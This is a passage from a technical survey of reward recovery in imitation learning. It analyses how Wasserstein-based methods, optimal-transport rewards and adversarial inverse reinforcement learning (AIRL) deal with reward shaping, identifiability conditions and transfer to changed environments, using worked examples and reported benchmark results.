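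However, the number of potentials does not determine whether a reward is usable. With a positive entropy weight λ, GAIL's learner at the saddle point is soft-optimal for the reward −log D = −g, so this reward can be used to retrain a policy in the original environment. Conversely, a single potential is useless as a reward when the learner matches the expert.

### What the distance leaves open

Once the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, μ_E(x) − μ(x) is zero everywhere. The dual sum is then zero for every f, so every 1-Lipschitz function attains the maximum, including any constant and, if the true reward is 1-Lipschitz, its negative. Korotin and colleagues point out this lack of uniqueness and prove that the potential's slope is unique wherever the learner's data lie, under conditions that include a transport plan that moves all the probability. Training aims to make the two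 measures equal, and that condition fails when they are, because no probability has to move.

The potential is also unstable just before a match. In the one-state example, it favours a₁ by 1 when the learner takes a₁ 79% of the time, but favours a₂ by 1 when the learner takes a₁ 81% of the time. GAIL's best discriminator would favour the same actions by only 0.03. The Wasserstein potential therefore doesn't fade as the learner improves, but it may reflect only the direction of the learner's last small error.

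At the saddle point, the entropy term determines the reward. Matching the expert still requires a reward gap of λ log 4. The Lipschitz constraint caps the gap at the distance between the actions, which is 1 here, so it has the same effect as the earlier limits of ±0.5 on each reward. The learner matches the expert at λ = 0.5 but takes a₁ only 73.1% of the time at λ = 1. At λ = 0, the gap is 0 and the reward is constant, as in GAIL.

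The bound depends on the metric, so changing the distance between the actions changes the result:

| Distance between the actions | Reward gap and policy at λ = 1 | Reward gap and policy at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, a₁ 62% of the time | 0.5, a₁ 73% of the time |
| 1 | 1, a₁ 73% of the time | 0.693, a₁ 80% of the time |
| 2 | 1.386, a₁ 80% of the time | 0.693, a₁ 80% of the time |

The expert is identical in every row. On a real robot, the same thing happens when an engineer records joint angles in degrees instead of radians, which makes differences in angle count 57 times as much in a Euclidean metric. The engineer may have no principled reason to prefer one unit, but the choice determines which rewards the method can return.

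With several states, the ambiguity between a reward and its shaped versions remains. The pad-robot expert heads for the pad 71% of the time at λ = 1. Suppose the distance between two state-action pairs is 1 if only the state or only the action differs, and 2 if both do. The true reward, 1 on the pad and 0 off it, is then 1-Lipschitz, and so is log π_E, whose values differ by at most 0.9. Both rewards therefore solve the Wasserstein problem exactly, although log π_E is only the cloned policy written as a reward.

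Xiao and colleagues' other formulation leaves this choice even more open. They derive a cost function for rewards that turns the general inverse reinforcement learning problem into theirs. In the notation used for GAIL's ψ, it is

ψ(r) = max over μ in M of [r·(μ_E − μ) − W(μ,μ_E)].

Shaping leaves r·(μ_E − μ) unchanged, so this ψ has the same value for a reward and for all of its shaped versions.

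How far the critic and policy are updated in each round also affects whether training reaches the saddle-point reward. At λ = 0.5, a critic trained to its optimum in every round would have a gap of 1 until the learner took a₁ more than 80% of the time, and then a gap of −1. The soft-optimal learner takes a₁ 88% of the time when the gap is 1, so it would overshoot and the reward would keep reversing. If the critic instead took small steps and the policy were fully updated after each one, the gap would gradually approach 0.693. WAIL takes one critic step and one policy step per round, which is closer to the second procedure but does not guarantee that the gap reaches 0.693.

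### What WAIL's convergence theorem proves

Xiao and colleagues state in Theorem 4.1 that WAIL returns a final reward and its corresponding optimal policy. In each round k, WAIL limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies to δₖ. The theorem assumes that the sum of √δₖ over all rounds is finite.

The proof depends mainly on that assumption. By Pinsker's inequality, round k can change the probability of any action by at most √(δₖ/2). If these changes have a finite sum, the policy must converge, whatever reward it receives. The next step is an argument that the critic converges to the best critic for that final policy.

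The policy may still have stopped in a bad place. Suppose δₖ = 0.01/k⁴, which satisfies the assumption. A one-state learner that starts at 50% can then move by at most 11.6 percentage points, however many rounds it runs, so it can never reach 80%. The proof also treats the critic's objective as concave in its parameters, which is not generally true of neural networks. In the experiments, δₖ was 0.01 in every round, so the sum is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

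### WAIL's experiments

Xiao and colleagues compared WAIL with GAIL and behavioural cloning on nine simulated control tasks. They gave each method 1 to 100 expert trajectories, depending on the task, each with about 50 state-action pairs. On the three simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, all three methods nearly matched the expert with one trajectory. The other six tasks involve simulated robots, and the table shows the average true returns on these tasks with one trajectory.

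| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | WAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 7,089 | 0 | 5,940 | 7,092 |
| Walker2d | 8,282 | 4 | 355 | 8,032 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,777 | 1,220 | −6,648 | 6,623 |
| Ant | 7,581 | 1,916 | 1,354 | 8,551 |
| Humanoid | 8,267 | 155 | 597 | 8,626 |
| Reacher | −231 | −560 | −198,917 | −489 |

WAIL imitated much better than GAIL with very little data. With more trajectories, the advantage shrank or disappeared on several tasks. GAIL scored 8,399 on Walker2d with 10 trajectories, compared with 7,455 for WAIL, and was slightly ahead on Hopper and HalfCheetah with 25.

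The Humanoid score is less impressive than it looks. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) note in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* that a score of 5,000 on this task corresponds to standing. Episodes usually last up to 1,000 steps, but Xiao and colleagues allowed 2,000, so standing throughout would score about 10,000. Their expert's scores averaged less than that and varied widely.

Xiao and colleagues plotted the learned rewards for Humanoid, which has 376 state variables and 17 action variables. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the expert's state-action pairs vary most. They converted each point on that plane back into a full state-action pair, computed its reward, and rescaled the results to lie between 0 and 1. The expert's pairs formed two wings on the plane. WAIL's reward rose along the wings, and with 80 or more trajectories it formed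 a smooth surface. GAIL's discriminator saturated with few trajectories, and with 25 it gave nearly the same reward almost everywhere.

This comparison supports the claim that WAIL's critic does not become flat in practice, but it is much weaker evidence that the critic recovered the expert's reward. A plane shows only 2 of 393 dimensions, many of its points may be poses the robot cannot reach, and the rescaling hides the size of the reward differences. The Lipschitz penalty encourages smoothness whether or not the reward is right. GAIL's flat surface also came with a good policy, which scored 8,754, so the flatness is expected after successful imitation with little or no entropy.

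Xiao and colleagues do not list λ among WAIL's training settings, but say that only Reacher needed the entropy term. If λ was zero, the saddle-point reward is constant up to shaping when the learner matches the expert and visits every state-action pair. Any other structure in the final critic must then come from an imperfect match, the penalty or unfinished training. They did not train a new policy on the final reward. They suggest that a transport map between two tasks could carry the reward from one to the other, but leave this to future work.

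### Keeping the critic Lipschitz

A neural network does not automatically satisfy the Lipschitz constraint, and the method used to impose it changes what the critic learns. Korotin and colleagues review several methods for imposing the constraint in Wasserstein GANs, which generate images.

The oldest way to enforce the Lipschitz constraint is weight clipping, which keeps every weight of the network between −c and c. This makes the network K-Lipschitz for some unknown K. The maximum of the objective is then about K times the Wasserstein distance, and the reward is scaled by the same factor. For a soft-optimal learner, this is equivalent to dividing the entropy weight λ by K. Spectral normalisation gives a more precise guarantee but excludes some functions that satisfy the constraint.

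A gradient penalty instead draws random points on the lines between the learner's pairs and the expert's, and usually penalizes the critic if the size of its slope there is above or below 1. Penalizing small slopes keeps the critic from becoming flat, but it can make the recovered reward increase in an arbitrary direction. Suppose that actions are numbers on a line and the learner already matches the expert. The rest of the critic's objective is then zero, so only the penalty matters. The rewards r(a) = a and r(a) = −a both avoid the penalty, while a constant reward does not.

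The one-sided version penalizes only slopes above 1. Milne and Nachman (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, prove that a critic with this penalty computes a different transport cost, in which moving probability through a crowded region costs extra. This cost is strictly greater than W whenever the two distributions differ. With κ/2 as the penalty's weight, the best critic's slope at a point with traffic is

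1 + m/(κσ),

where m is the amount of probability that flows through the point and σ is how densely the penalty samples there. A true Wasserstein potential has a slope of 1 along the same route, however much probability moves. The penalised critic is therefore steeper where more of the learner's behaviour has to change. That could help training, but it means that the size of the reward depends on the current learner and on where the penalty happens to sample.

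WAIL uses a soft penalty. For each learner pair x and expert pair y, it subtracts from the critic's objective the square of any amount by which r(y) − r(x) exceeds d(x,y), divided by 4ε. In the one-state example with ε = 0.01 and a learner that picks at random, the best reward gap rises only from 1 to 1.015. Xiao and colleagues also describe an exponential penalty, ε exp((r(y) − r(x) − d(x,y))/ε), which is never exactly zero. When the one-state learner matches the expert, the only best reward gap under this penalty is 0, so it removes the ambiguity by selecting the constant reward. Xiao and colleagues found the squared penalty more stable and used it in all their experiments.

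### How close trained critics come to the potential

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested the gradient penalty on two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs, for which an exact solver gave a distance of 41.21. They trained a critic on these sets for 300,000 updates, then divided its estimate by its largest measured slope to correct for violations of the slope constraint. The corrected estimate was about ten times too small in every setting they tried. The critic's task is harder in ordinary training, where it gets perhaps ten updates before the other network changes.

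The critic underestimated the distance even in two dimensions. When a generator was trained to copy eight clusters of points in a plane, the true distance at the end was 6.92 times the critic's normalised estimate. Normalising means dividing by the critic's largest slope, which is a severe correction because one steep spot lowers the whole estimate. Even so, a 1-Lipschitz function that attains a tenth of the maximum is not close to a Wasserstein potential.

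Korotin and colleagues tested how well Wasserstein methods recover the potential's gradient as well as the distance. They built pairs of distributions by choosing a 1-Lipschitz function and moving each point some distance in its direction of steepest descent, which makes that function the exact potential. They then tested eleven methods in up to 128 dimensions, and ten of them on images with up to 12,288 dimensions. None estimated the distance reliably, but most critics' gradients pointed in roughly the right direction. On the largest images, the cosine of the angle between the true and learned gradients was above 0.9 for gradient penalties, where 1 would be perfect, and lower for clipping and spectral normalisation. Soft penalties of WAIL's kind gave biased potentials, and the bias was huge for complicated distributions in many dimensions. The soft-penalty method they tested trains two networks,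 while WAIL trains one, so this result may not carry over exactly.

A critic that slopes in the right direction is enough to train an image generator, which changes each image by following that slope. Reinforcement learning, however, usually trains a policy on the critic's values, summed over many steps. If the critic slopes in the right direction everywhere but ten times too steeply in one region, the policy may do much worse elsewhere in order to do slightly better there. The evidence on slopes is therefore less reassuring for a reward than for an image generator.

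Small datasets add an error that a better critic cannot remove. Two finite samples from the same distribution usually have a nonzero Wasserstein distance between them, and in d dimensions the error from using n samples shrinks only like n^(−1/d). For a simple bell-shaped distribution in 20 dimensions, Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolate that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples. Imitation data may vary in fewer dimensions than the robot has sensors, but one trajectory of 50 pairs is still a very small sample. Even a perfect critic for such a sample would partly reward closeness to the pairs that happened to be recorded.

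Estimating the Wasserstein distance more accurately does not necessarily improve training. Stanczuk and colleagues trained one face generator with a gradient penalty and another with a method that estimated the distance between batches very accurately. The first produced realistic faces and the second produced blurry ones. They conclude that generators trained with the penalty succeed because it regularises the critic, not because the critic measures the Wasserstein distance. WAIL may learn good policies for a similar reason, in which case those policies are little evidence that its critic is a Wasserstein potential.

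### Rewards from a transport plan

Some methods avoid training a critic to find the potential and compute the transport plan directly from recorded data. Suppose the learner's episode has N steps, so that each step carries probability 1/N. Given a plan T, the cost of step i is

cᵢ = Σⱼ d(xᵢ,yⱼ) T(i,j),

and the reward is −cᵢ or some decreasing function of cᵢ. Adding up the costs gives the Wasserstein distance between the episode and the demonstrations, so maximising the total reward −Σcᵢ minimises that distance.

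The best plan depends on the whole episode, so a learner could not receive this reward until the end. PWIL, the method in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, uses a greedy plan instead. Each new step goes to the nearest expert pair that still has room, and each expert pair can absorb only its own share of the total probability. The greedy plan may cost more than the best one, but it provides a reward at every step. With k state and action variables in total, the reward is

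rᵢ = 5 exp(−5Ncᵢ/√k).

Suppose the demonstration in the one-state example contains a₁ four times and a₂ once, and the learner also takes five steps. The first four times it chooses a₁, the cost is zero. If it chooses a₁ a fifth time, only the expert's a₂ is still unmatched, so the step has a positive cost. The learner earns the maximum reward only by taking a₁ exactly four times and a₂ once. It can thus learn an 80/20 mix from this reward without an entropy bonus, which a fixed reward r(a) allows only by making both actions equally good.

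Dadashi and colleagues derive PWIL's reward rule from the demonstrations before training begins, and the rule never changes. But the reward for an action depends on everything the learner has already done in the episode. In the example, the fifth a₁ earns less only because the quota has run out, although the expert clearly favours a₁. We therefore cannot infer what the expert values from such a reward.

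Dadashi and colleagues also tested a version of PWIL in which any number of the agent's steps can be matched to the same expert state-action pair. The cost of a step is then its distance from the nearest expert pair, which is a fixed function of state and action. This is the simplest way to turn PWIL's reward into a function that an engineer could reuse, but it made the imitation significantly worse on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

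The full version of PWIL consistently scored over 7,000 on Humanoid with one demonstration, which means that the robot ran. On most tasks, its learners also ended up closer to the expert in Wasserstein distance than *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*'s did. For these tasks, PWIL divides each variable by its standard deviation in the demonstrations before measuring distances. Without this rescaling, performance dropped significantly on every task except Hopper.

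In *Imitation Learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, Papagiannis and Li (2020) compute a slightly smoothed version of the optimal transport plan at the end of each episode, using the fast Sinkhorn algorithm. They note that the same state-action pair can receive very different rewards in different episodes, and suspect that this makes learning difficult. They therefore train a network to choose a metric that places the learner's pairs far from the expert's. This makes the method adversarial again, and the metric changes from round to round.

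The method mostly failed when the learned metric was replaced with cosine distance, a fixed metric that compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. With two demonstrations, the return fell from 4,665 to −1,644 on HalfCheetah and from 3,566 to 61 on Walker2d. On Hopper, the return fell from 3,377 to 265 even though the learner was closer to the expert under the cosine metric, at a distance of 0.036 instead of 0.073.

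### Labelling recorded data

A fixed cosine metric can sometimes work. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses one to add rewards to existing recordings. Its method, OTR, computes a transport plan from each recorded trajectory to an expert demonstration and gives every step a reward based on its transport cost. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns only from recorded data, then trains a new policy on the labelled recordings.

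This directly tests grade 2, retraining in the original environment, because OTR computes all the rewards before the new policy begins to learn. On nine datasets from simulated walking and running robots, policies trained on OTR's rewards with one demonstration scored a total of 685.5, compared with 692.4 for the same algorithm with the true rewards. OTR's rewards led to slightly higher scores than the true rewards on maze navigation (384.0 against 378.0) and robot-hand tasks (122.2 against 118.1).

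The labels mattered. A baseline that gave every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward scored 494.9 on the walking and running tasks, and a learned reward model that contrasts the demonstrations with the unlabelled data scored 588.5. But cloning only the 10% of trajectories with the highest true returns scored 666.2. Much of OTR's success could come from telling good trajectories from bad ones, which is easier than assigning the correct reward to every possible action. Luo and colleagues also took each demonstration from the benchmark's datasets, choosing the trajectory with the highest true return, which favoured a method that rewards similarity.

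OTR assigns rewards only to recorded steps. To label a new episode, an engineer must keep the demonstrations and the metric and compute a new transport plan. The plan also ignores the order of events, which Zhu and colleagues describe as treating a trajectory as a bag of states. If the state records only a door's angle, a robot that closes the door visits the same states as an expert who opens it, and both earn the maximum reward. Including the door's velocity in the state would distinguish the two motions.

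The choice of metric can also determine whether the reward still favours the right behaviour after the environment changes. In a ten-step demonstration, the pad robot presses "switch" once off the pad and then "stay" nine times on it. Someone then swaps the two buttons' functions. If the metric compares only states, as OTR's does, the robot matches the demonstration perfectly by moving to the pad and remaining there, which is the right behaviour. If each differing state and each differing action adds 1 to the distance, the right behaviour has a total transport cost of 10 before dividing by the number of steps, because all ten button presses differ from the demonstration. Pressing "stay" every time has a total of only 5, although the robot then spends half its time off the pad.

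Comparing only states does not help if the new robot cannot reach the old states, or if different states serve the same purpose. Researchers can try to learn a better metric. For a simulated door-opening task with camera images, Dadashi and colleagues trained a network to align frames from the same stage of 25 human demonstrations and measured distances between the network's outputs. Using these distances, PWIL solved the task consistently. *Align Your Intents* (2024) similarly computes the transport plan in a learned space where distances reflect how far apart two states are in time. Such metrics can remove irrelevant differences between camera images, but they depend on their training data. The time between states may change when the dynamics change, so a metric based on it could need retraining before the reward can be reused.

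## Separating the reward from shaping: adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

A new agent trained with a critic that mixes the expert's reward with shaping may only learn to repeat the expert's old choices. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues proposed as an alternative to GAIL, is meant to separate the two during training. One part of its discriminator learns a reward and another learns a shaping function, which the engineer discards after training, keeping only the reward. In this section, D is again the probability that behaviour came from the expert.

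### A discriminator that contains the policy

GAIL's discriminator has to estimate how often the expert does something compared with the learner. Half of that comparison needs no estimating, because a program can compute the probability that its own policy gives to any action. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, put this probability into the discriminator. For a whole trajectory τ, it computes

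D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ)),

where π(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the learner's policy and f is a function that training adjusts. The best discriminator divides the expert's probability by the sum of the expert's and the learner's. The best f is therefore the logarithm of the expert's probability, whatever the learner does. In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with deterministic dynamics, that logarithm is the trajectory's total reward plus a constant. Finn and colleagues show that training this discriminator and the policy together is mathematically equivalent to a sample-based algorithm for that older problem.

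Fu and colleagues implemented the trajectory version and found that it learned poorly. With 50 demonstrations, it scored 461 on Ant, where the expert scored 1,538, and −671 on HalfCheetah, where the expert scored 1,811. They blame overfitting and noisy estimates. Small differences add up over a trajectory. If each of 100 steps raises the log-odds by 0.1, D is 0.99995 for the whole trajectory. The learner also gets only one score for all 100 steps.

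AIRL applies the same idea to single state-action pairs:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

Dividing D by 1 − D leaves exp f/π, so the log-odds reward that AIRL gives its learner is

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The second term acts as an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, even if the learner's reinforcement learning algorithm adds none. This version scored 1,239 on Ant and 1,840 on HalfCheetah, close to GAIL's 1,359 and 1,643.

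### The advantage as a reward

If training succeeds, the learner matches the expert and D is 1/2 for every state-action pair. Then exp f = π = π_E, so f = log π_E. The surrogate reward f − log π is zero everywhere, but f still differs between actions.

For a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1, log π_E(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). This difference is the soft advantage, which measures how good an action is compared with the value of the state. Writing out Q gives

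f(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)|s,a] − V(s),

which is the true reward shaped with Φ = V. It is also the v = 0 reward again, which works for retraining in the original environment but leads to the expert's old choices under any dynamics.

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states, S, A and B, and no discounting. From S, button a leads to A and button b leads to B. From A or B, the agent can only return to S. The true reward is 1 for each return from A and −1 for each return from B, so the best policy always presses a. Shaping with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1 moves the reward one step earlier, so pressing a earns 1, pressing b earns −1, and returning earns nothing. Pressing a is still best. But if the buttons are swapped so that a leads to B, an agent with the shaped reward still presses a and gets a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

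### Splitting f into a reward and a shaping term

AIRL's remedy is to build shaping into the discriminator. The full method uses

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g and h are separate functions, usually neural networks. The soft advantage already has this form if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic: g can be r and h can be V. The engineer wants to know whether g must be r.

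Let w(s) = h(s) − V(s) be the error in the learned value function. Setting the learned f equal to the soft advantage gives

g(s) − r(s) = w(s) − γw(s′).

The left side depends only on s, so w must be the same for every state that the agent can reach from s in one step. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either one from the same state in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, w equals a constant c everywhere. Then g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c, so AIRL has recovered the true reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues call this requirement on the dynamics the decomposability condition.

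The pad robot satisfies this condition because it can move from either state to either state. At λ = 1, its expert gives f = −0.34 for heading to the pad and −1.24 for heading off it. The difference of 0.9 must equal γ(h(B) − h(A)), so h is 1 higher on the pad. Comparing "stay in B" with "stay in A" then gives g(B) − g(A) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, the true gap. A robot trained on g after the rewiring learns to use the new buttons to reach the pad.

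Fu and colleagues tested this on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new dynamics. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL returned a shaped reward, and a policy trained on it did only slightly better than random under the new dynamics.

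### When the true reward depends on the action

The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, but many experts also care about which actions they take. A driver may dislike hard braking, and designers of simulated robots often penalize motor use. In the one-state example, a state-only reward gives both actions the same reward, so the learner takes each half the time.

The restriction on g may partly explain AIRL's imitation scores. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when g could depend on the action and 892 when it could not. On Ant the drop was smaller, from 1,239 to 1,089.

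Cao and colleagues give a test for whether any state-only reward can explain an expert. Choose one action a₀ for comparison. A state-only reward exists if and only if some function v satisfies

λ[log π_E(a|s) − log π_E(a₀|s)] = γ(E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,a₀])

for every state and action. There are usually many more equations than values of v, so an expert can fail the test. Passing it does not prove that the true reward is state-only. The pad robot's behaviour passes, but an expert whose true reward was log π_E, which depends on the button, would behave identically.

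### When actions have random results

The proof above assumes that the current state and action determine the next state. If the next state is random, the expert's behaviour constrains only the average of w over the possible next states.

Suppose the pad robot's buttons are disconnected, and at each step it lands on or off the pad with equal probability. Either state can follow either state, so all states are linked. But the expert acts at random because its actions have no effect, as in the earlier environment, and AIRL with a state-only g would return a constant reward. Fu and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics in their theorem about AIRL's output, but their more general theorem about state-only rewards assumes only that the states are linked, and this example contradicts it. Cao and colleagues make the same point with an environment where every transition is possible but the agent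 has only one action.

AIRL can also go wrong when the behaviour does determine the reward. Suppose each button now does the opposite of what it should 10% of the time. The soft-optimal expert aims for the pad 67% of the time, and an observer who knows the dynamics can infer the true reward gap of 1. AIRL's f, however, depends on where the robot landed, not where it aimed, so a robot that lands on the pad by accident gets the same f as one that aimed for it. Even if the learner matches the expert exactly, the best discriminator of this form gives g a gap of only 0.61. A learner that optimised this reward would aim for the pad 61% of the time, so it would drift away from the expert.

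Replacing h(s′) with its average over possible next states would fix the error, but computing that average requires a model of the dynamics. Fu and colleagues say that when transitions are random, f is a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Their theorem covers the 16-state experiment only if each action there had a single possible outcome.

### When some states are not linked

In a deterministic environment, two states may not be linked even if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Gleave and Toyer give the example of an agent that moves one square at a time on a checkerboard. Each move takes the agent to a square of the other color, so squares are linked only to squares of the same color.

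Every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour, so we can add any constant to the reward on white squares and a different one on black squares without changing its behaviour. Suppose a method returns the true reward plus 10 on white squares only. The error does no harm until someone adds a "stay" action. The agent may then stop on a white square and collect the extra 10 at every step rather than every other step.

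Fu and colleagues' example with S, A and B has this structure too, since S always alternates with A or B. Making the reward depend only on the state would correct the agent's choice after the buttons are swapped, but it would not identify the reward up to a constant.

Gleave and Toyer note that a "stay" action makes the checkerboard satisfy the condition. They could not determine whether it holds for standard benchmarks such as simulated robots and Atari games. Fu and colleagues state that it holds in all the environments they used.

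A simple mechanical system shows why that is hard to take for granted. Suppose a cart has position x and velocity v, and a force a acts on it for one unit of time, so that x′ = x + v + a/2 and v′ = v + a. Then x′ − v′/2 = x + v/2, whatever the force. All the states that the cart can reach in one step share this value, so chains of links never connect states with different values. As a result, with γ = 0.9, two state-only rewards, 0.95v for speed and 0.1x for position, lead to exactly the same behaviour. They favour different behaviour if the cart later meets a wall where its wheels can spin in place, because spinning increases only the first reward. This calculation does not settle the case of simulated robots, which have joints and contacts, but they too have many more state variables than motors.

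### The corrected condition

Cao and colleagues replace linking with a condition on how actions change the probabilities of next states. Let T(a) be the matrix whose rows give the next-state probabilities when the agent takes action a, and choose an action a₀ for comparison. If some state-only reward explains the expert, it is identified up to a constant if and only if the equations

[T(a) − T(a₀)]w = 0 for every action a

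have only constant solutions w.

Two state-only rewards that explain the same expert differ by w(s) − γE[w(s′)|s,a] for some w. Since neither reward depends on the action, the average of w over next states can't either, as the equations require. For the robot with disconnected buttons, T(a) − T(a₀) is zero, so any w is a solution. On the checkerboard, w can be 1 on white squares and 0 on black ones. An engineer who knows the dynamics can stack the matrices T(a) − T(a₀) for all actions and check that the rank is one less than the number of states.

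Cao and colleagues also show that linking is enough if the dynamics are deterministic, or if every state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. The robot whose buttons fail 10% of the time meets the second condition, because its two buttons lead to the pad with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

The condition may only barely hold. If the buttons fail 45% of the time, a reward gap of 1 changes the log-odds of aiming for the pad by only 0.09. An error of 0.01 in the estimated log-odds then becomes an error of 0.11 in the reward gap, ten times as much as with reliable buttons. Cao and colleagues warn about this instability in the related case of experts observed in two environments, and expect it here too.

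### When training stops short of a match

The theorem also assumes that AIRL reaches its optimum. For any learner, the best discriminator's log-odds equal log(μ_E/μ). Let d_E(s) and d(s) be the expert's and learner's discounted frequencies of visiting s. Solving for f gives

f = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d(s)).

If the other premises hold, the recovered reward is therefore

g(s) = r(s) + log(d_E(s)/d(s)) + constant.

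AIRL's g does not become flat after a match, but until then it includes a bonus for states that the learner visits too rarely. For the pad robot, whose expert heads for the pad 71% of the time, the effect is large:

| Learner heads for the pad | Recovered reward gap, B minus A |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1.78 |
| 71% | 1.00 |
| 85% | 0.39 |
| 95% | −0.20 |

If an engineer stops training after the learner has overshot to 95%, the frozen reward favours staying off the pad.

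Training is not guaranteed to reach a match. Gleave and Toyer show that AIRL's discriminator update agrees with a maximum-likelihood update when f is already the soft advantage for some reward. They point out that f may never satisfy this condition during training, so the result helps explain why AIRL might work but does not prove that it converges.

Behaviour determines a reward's size only relative to λ, so an expert with λ = 0.1 gives a g that varies ten times as much as the true reward. A deterministic expert is a bigger problem because it shows only one action in each state, so its data don't include the links through the other actions.

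Gleave and Toyer also observe that AIRL leaves the absorbing state out of its training loss and so cannot learn a reward for that state. In tasks that can end early, the recovered g can therefore have termination bias.

### The first transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point moved through a small maze to a goal. The only way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and they then disabled and shrank its two front legs. They trained a new policy on each learned reward in the changed environment and compared it with the policy GAIL had learned before the change and with a policy trained on the true reward. The scores are average true returns over five runs.

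| What they transferred | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Trajectory version's reward, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Trajectory version's reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The maze result is close to the best possible. AIRL's state-action reward did about as badly as GAIL's old policy because it rewarded the new agent for taking the old route, which was now blocked. On the ant, the state-only reward produced a new gait: the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs. But this policy earned only 41% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned, so the result supports partial transfer but does not show that AIRL recovered the reward up to a constant.

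Using a linear reward may have helped AIRL transfer. In these tasks, Fu and colleagues made g a linear function of its inputs and used a neural network only for h. If the inputs include speed, a linear g can reward running forwards but can express little that is more complicated. Both AIRL versions used a linear g, so the comparison between them still supports leaving out the action. The trajectory version used a neural network and also failed at imitation when the environment didn't change, so its poor transfer is little evidence of how well its kind of reward would transfer after successful training.

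### Later failures and the choice of optimiser

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites three later studies that found poor transfer, one by Arnob in 2020 and two by teams led by Xu and Hoshino in 2022. Those studies replaced AIRL's original policy optimiser with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus. The paper argues that SAC caused the failures. It recommends PPO for learning the reward in the original environment and SAC for training the new policy in the changed one.

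The researchers tested all four combinations of PPO and SAC for learning the reward and training the new policy. They ran each on five transfers, with five random seeds each. Three transfers were between mazes, one was to the disabled ant, and one was to an ant with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and training the new policy with SAC did best overall and came close to SAC with the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. The researchers also froze PPO's reward at six points late in training, between 4 and 5 million steps for the mazes and between 9 and 10 million for the ant. All six rewards transferred well, so the result did not depend on choosing a particularly good stopping point.

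These experiments are good evidence that the optimiser matters, but the explanation for it is weaker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues derive an additional error in SAC's recovered reward,

γα E[log π*(a′|s′)],

where α is the weight of SAC's entropy bonus and π* is the policy that the true reward makes optimal without any entropy bonus. If each state has a single best action, π* always takes it. The logarithm is then log 1 = 0, and the error disappears. They also say that PPO avoids the problem because it has no entropy term, but AIRL's surrogate reward already contains −log π, so PPO maximises entropy here as well.

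With a soft-optimal expert, an added entropy bonus distorts the reward because it keeps the learner from matching the expert. For the pad robot, the recovered gap rises from 1 to 1.04 with α = 0.1 and to 1.27 with α = 1. Neither error would stop a new robot from heading for the pad. Fu and colleagues report entropy weights of 1.0 for the maze and 0.1 for the ant, and their rewards still transferred.

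*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), a second paper by some of the same researchers, offers a different explanation. It argues that algorithms which reuse old experience have noisier updates. Its calculation multiplies each update by the probability of an action under the current policy, divided by the probability under the older policy that chose it, and variation in this ratio adds noise. But SAC normally uses no such ratio when it learns Q(s,a), because the value of an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it. The explanation is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the first paper's finding that AIRL with SAC learned faster and imitated better than AIRL with PPO on four simulated robots.

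Another possible cause is training the discriminator on replayed samples from older policies. These samples shift its log-odds, and in AIRL that shift ends up in f. In the earlier one-state example with 10% old samples, the gap in f is 1.56 instead of 1.39. In larger environments this error can vary from state to state, so part of it may end up in g and h.

Other researchers changed AIRL's objective instead of its optimiser. In 2019 Qureshi, Boots and Yip proposed EAIRL, which adds a term based on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future states. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues, EAIRL produced near-optimal rewards that transferred to changed environments. Empowerment may be a useful guide for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, but the choice then depends on the added term, because the shaped alternatives fit the demonstrations equally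 well.

### A rank condition on the wrong matrix

Both 2024 papers also try to replace the linking condition. They start correctly, from the fact that the error in a state-only reward, b(s) = g(s) − r(s), must satisfy

b(s) = w(s) − γE[w(s′)|s,a] for every action a.

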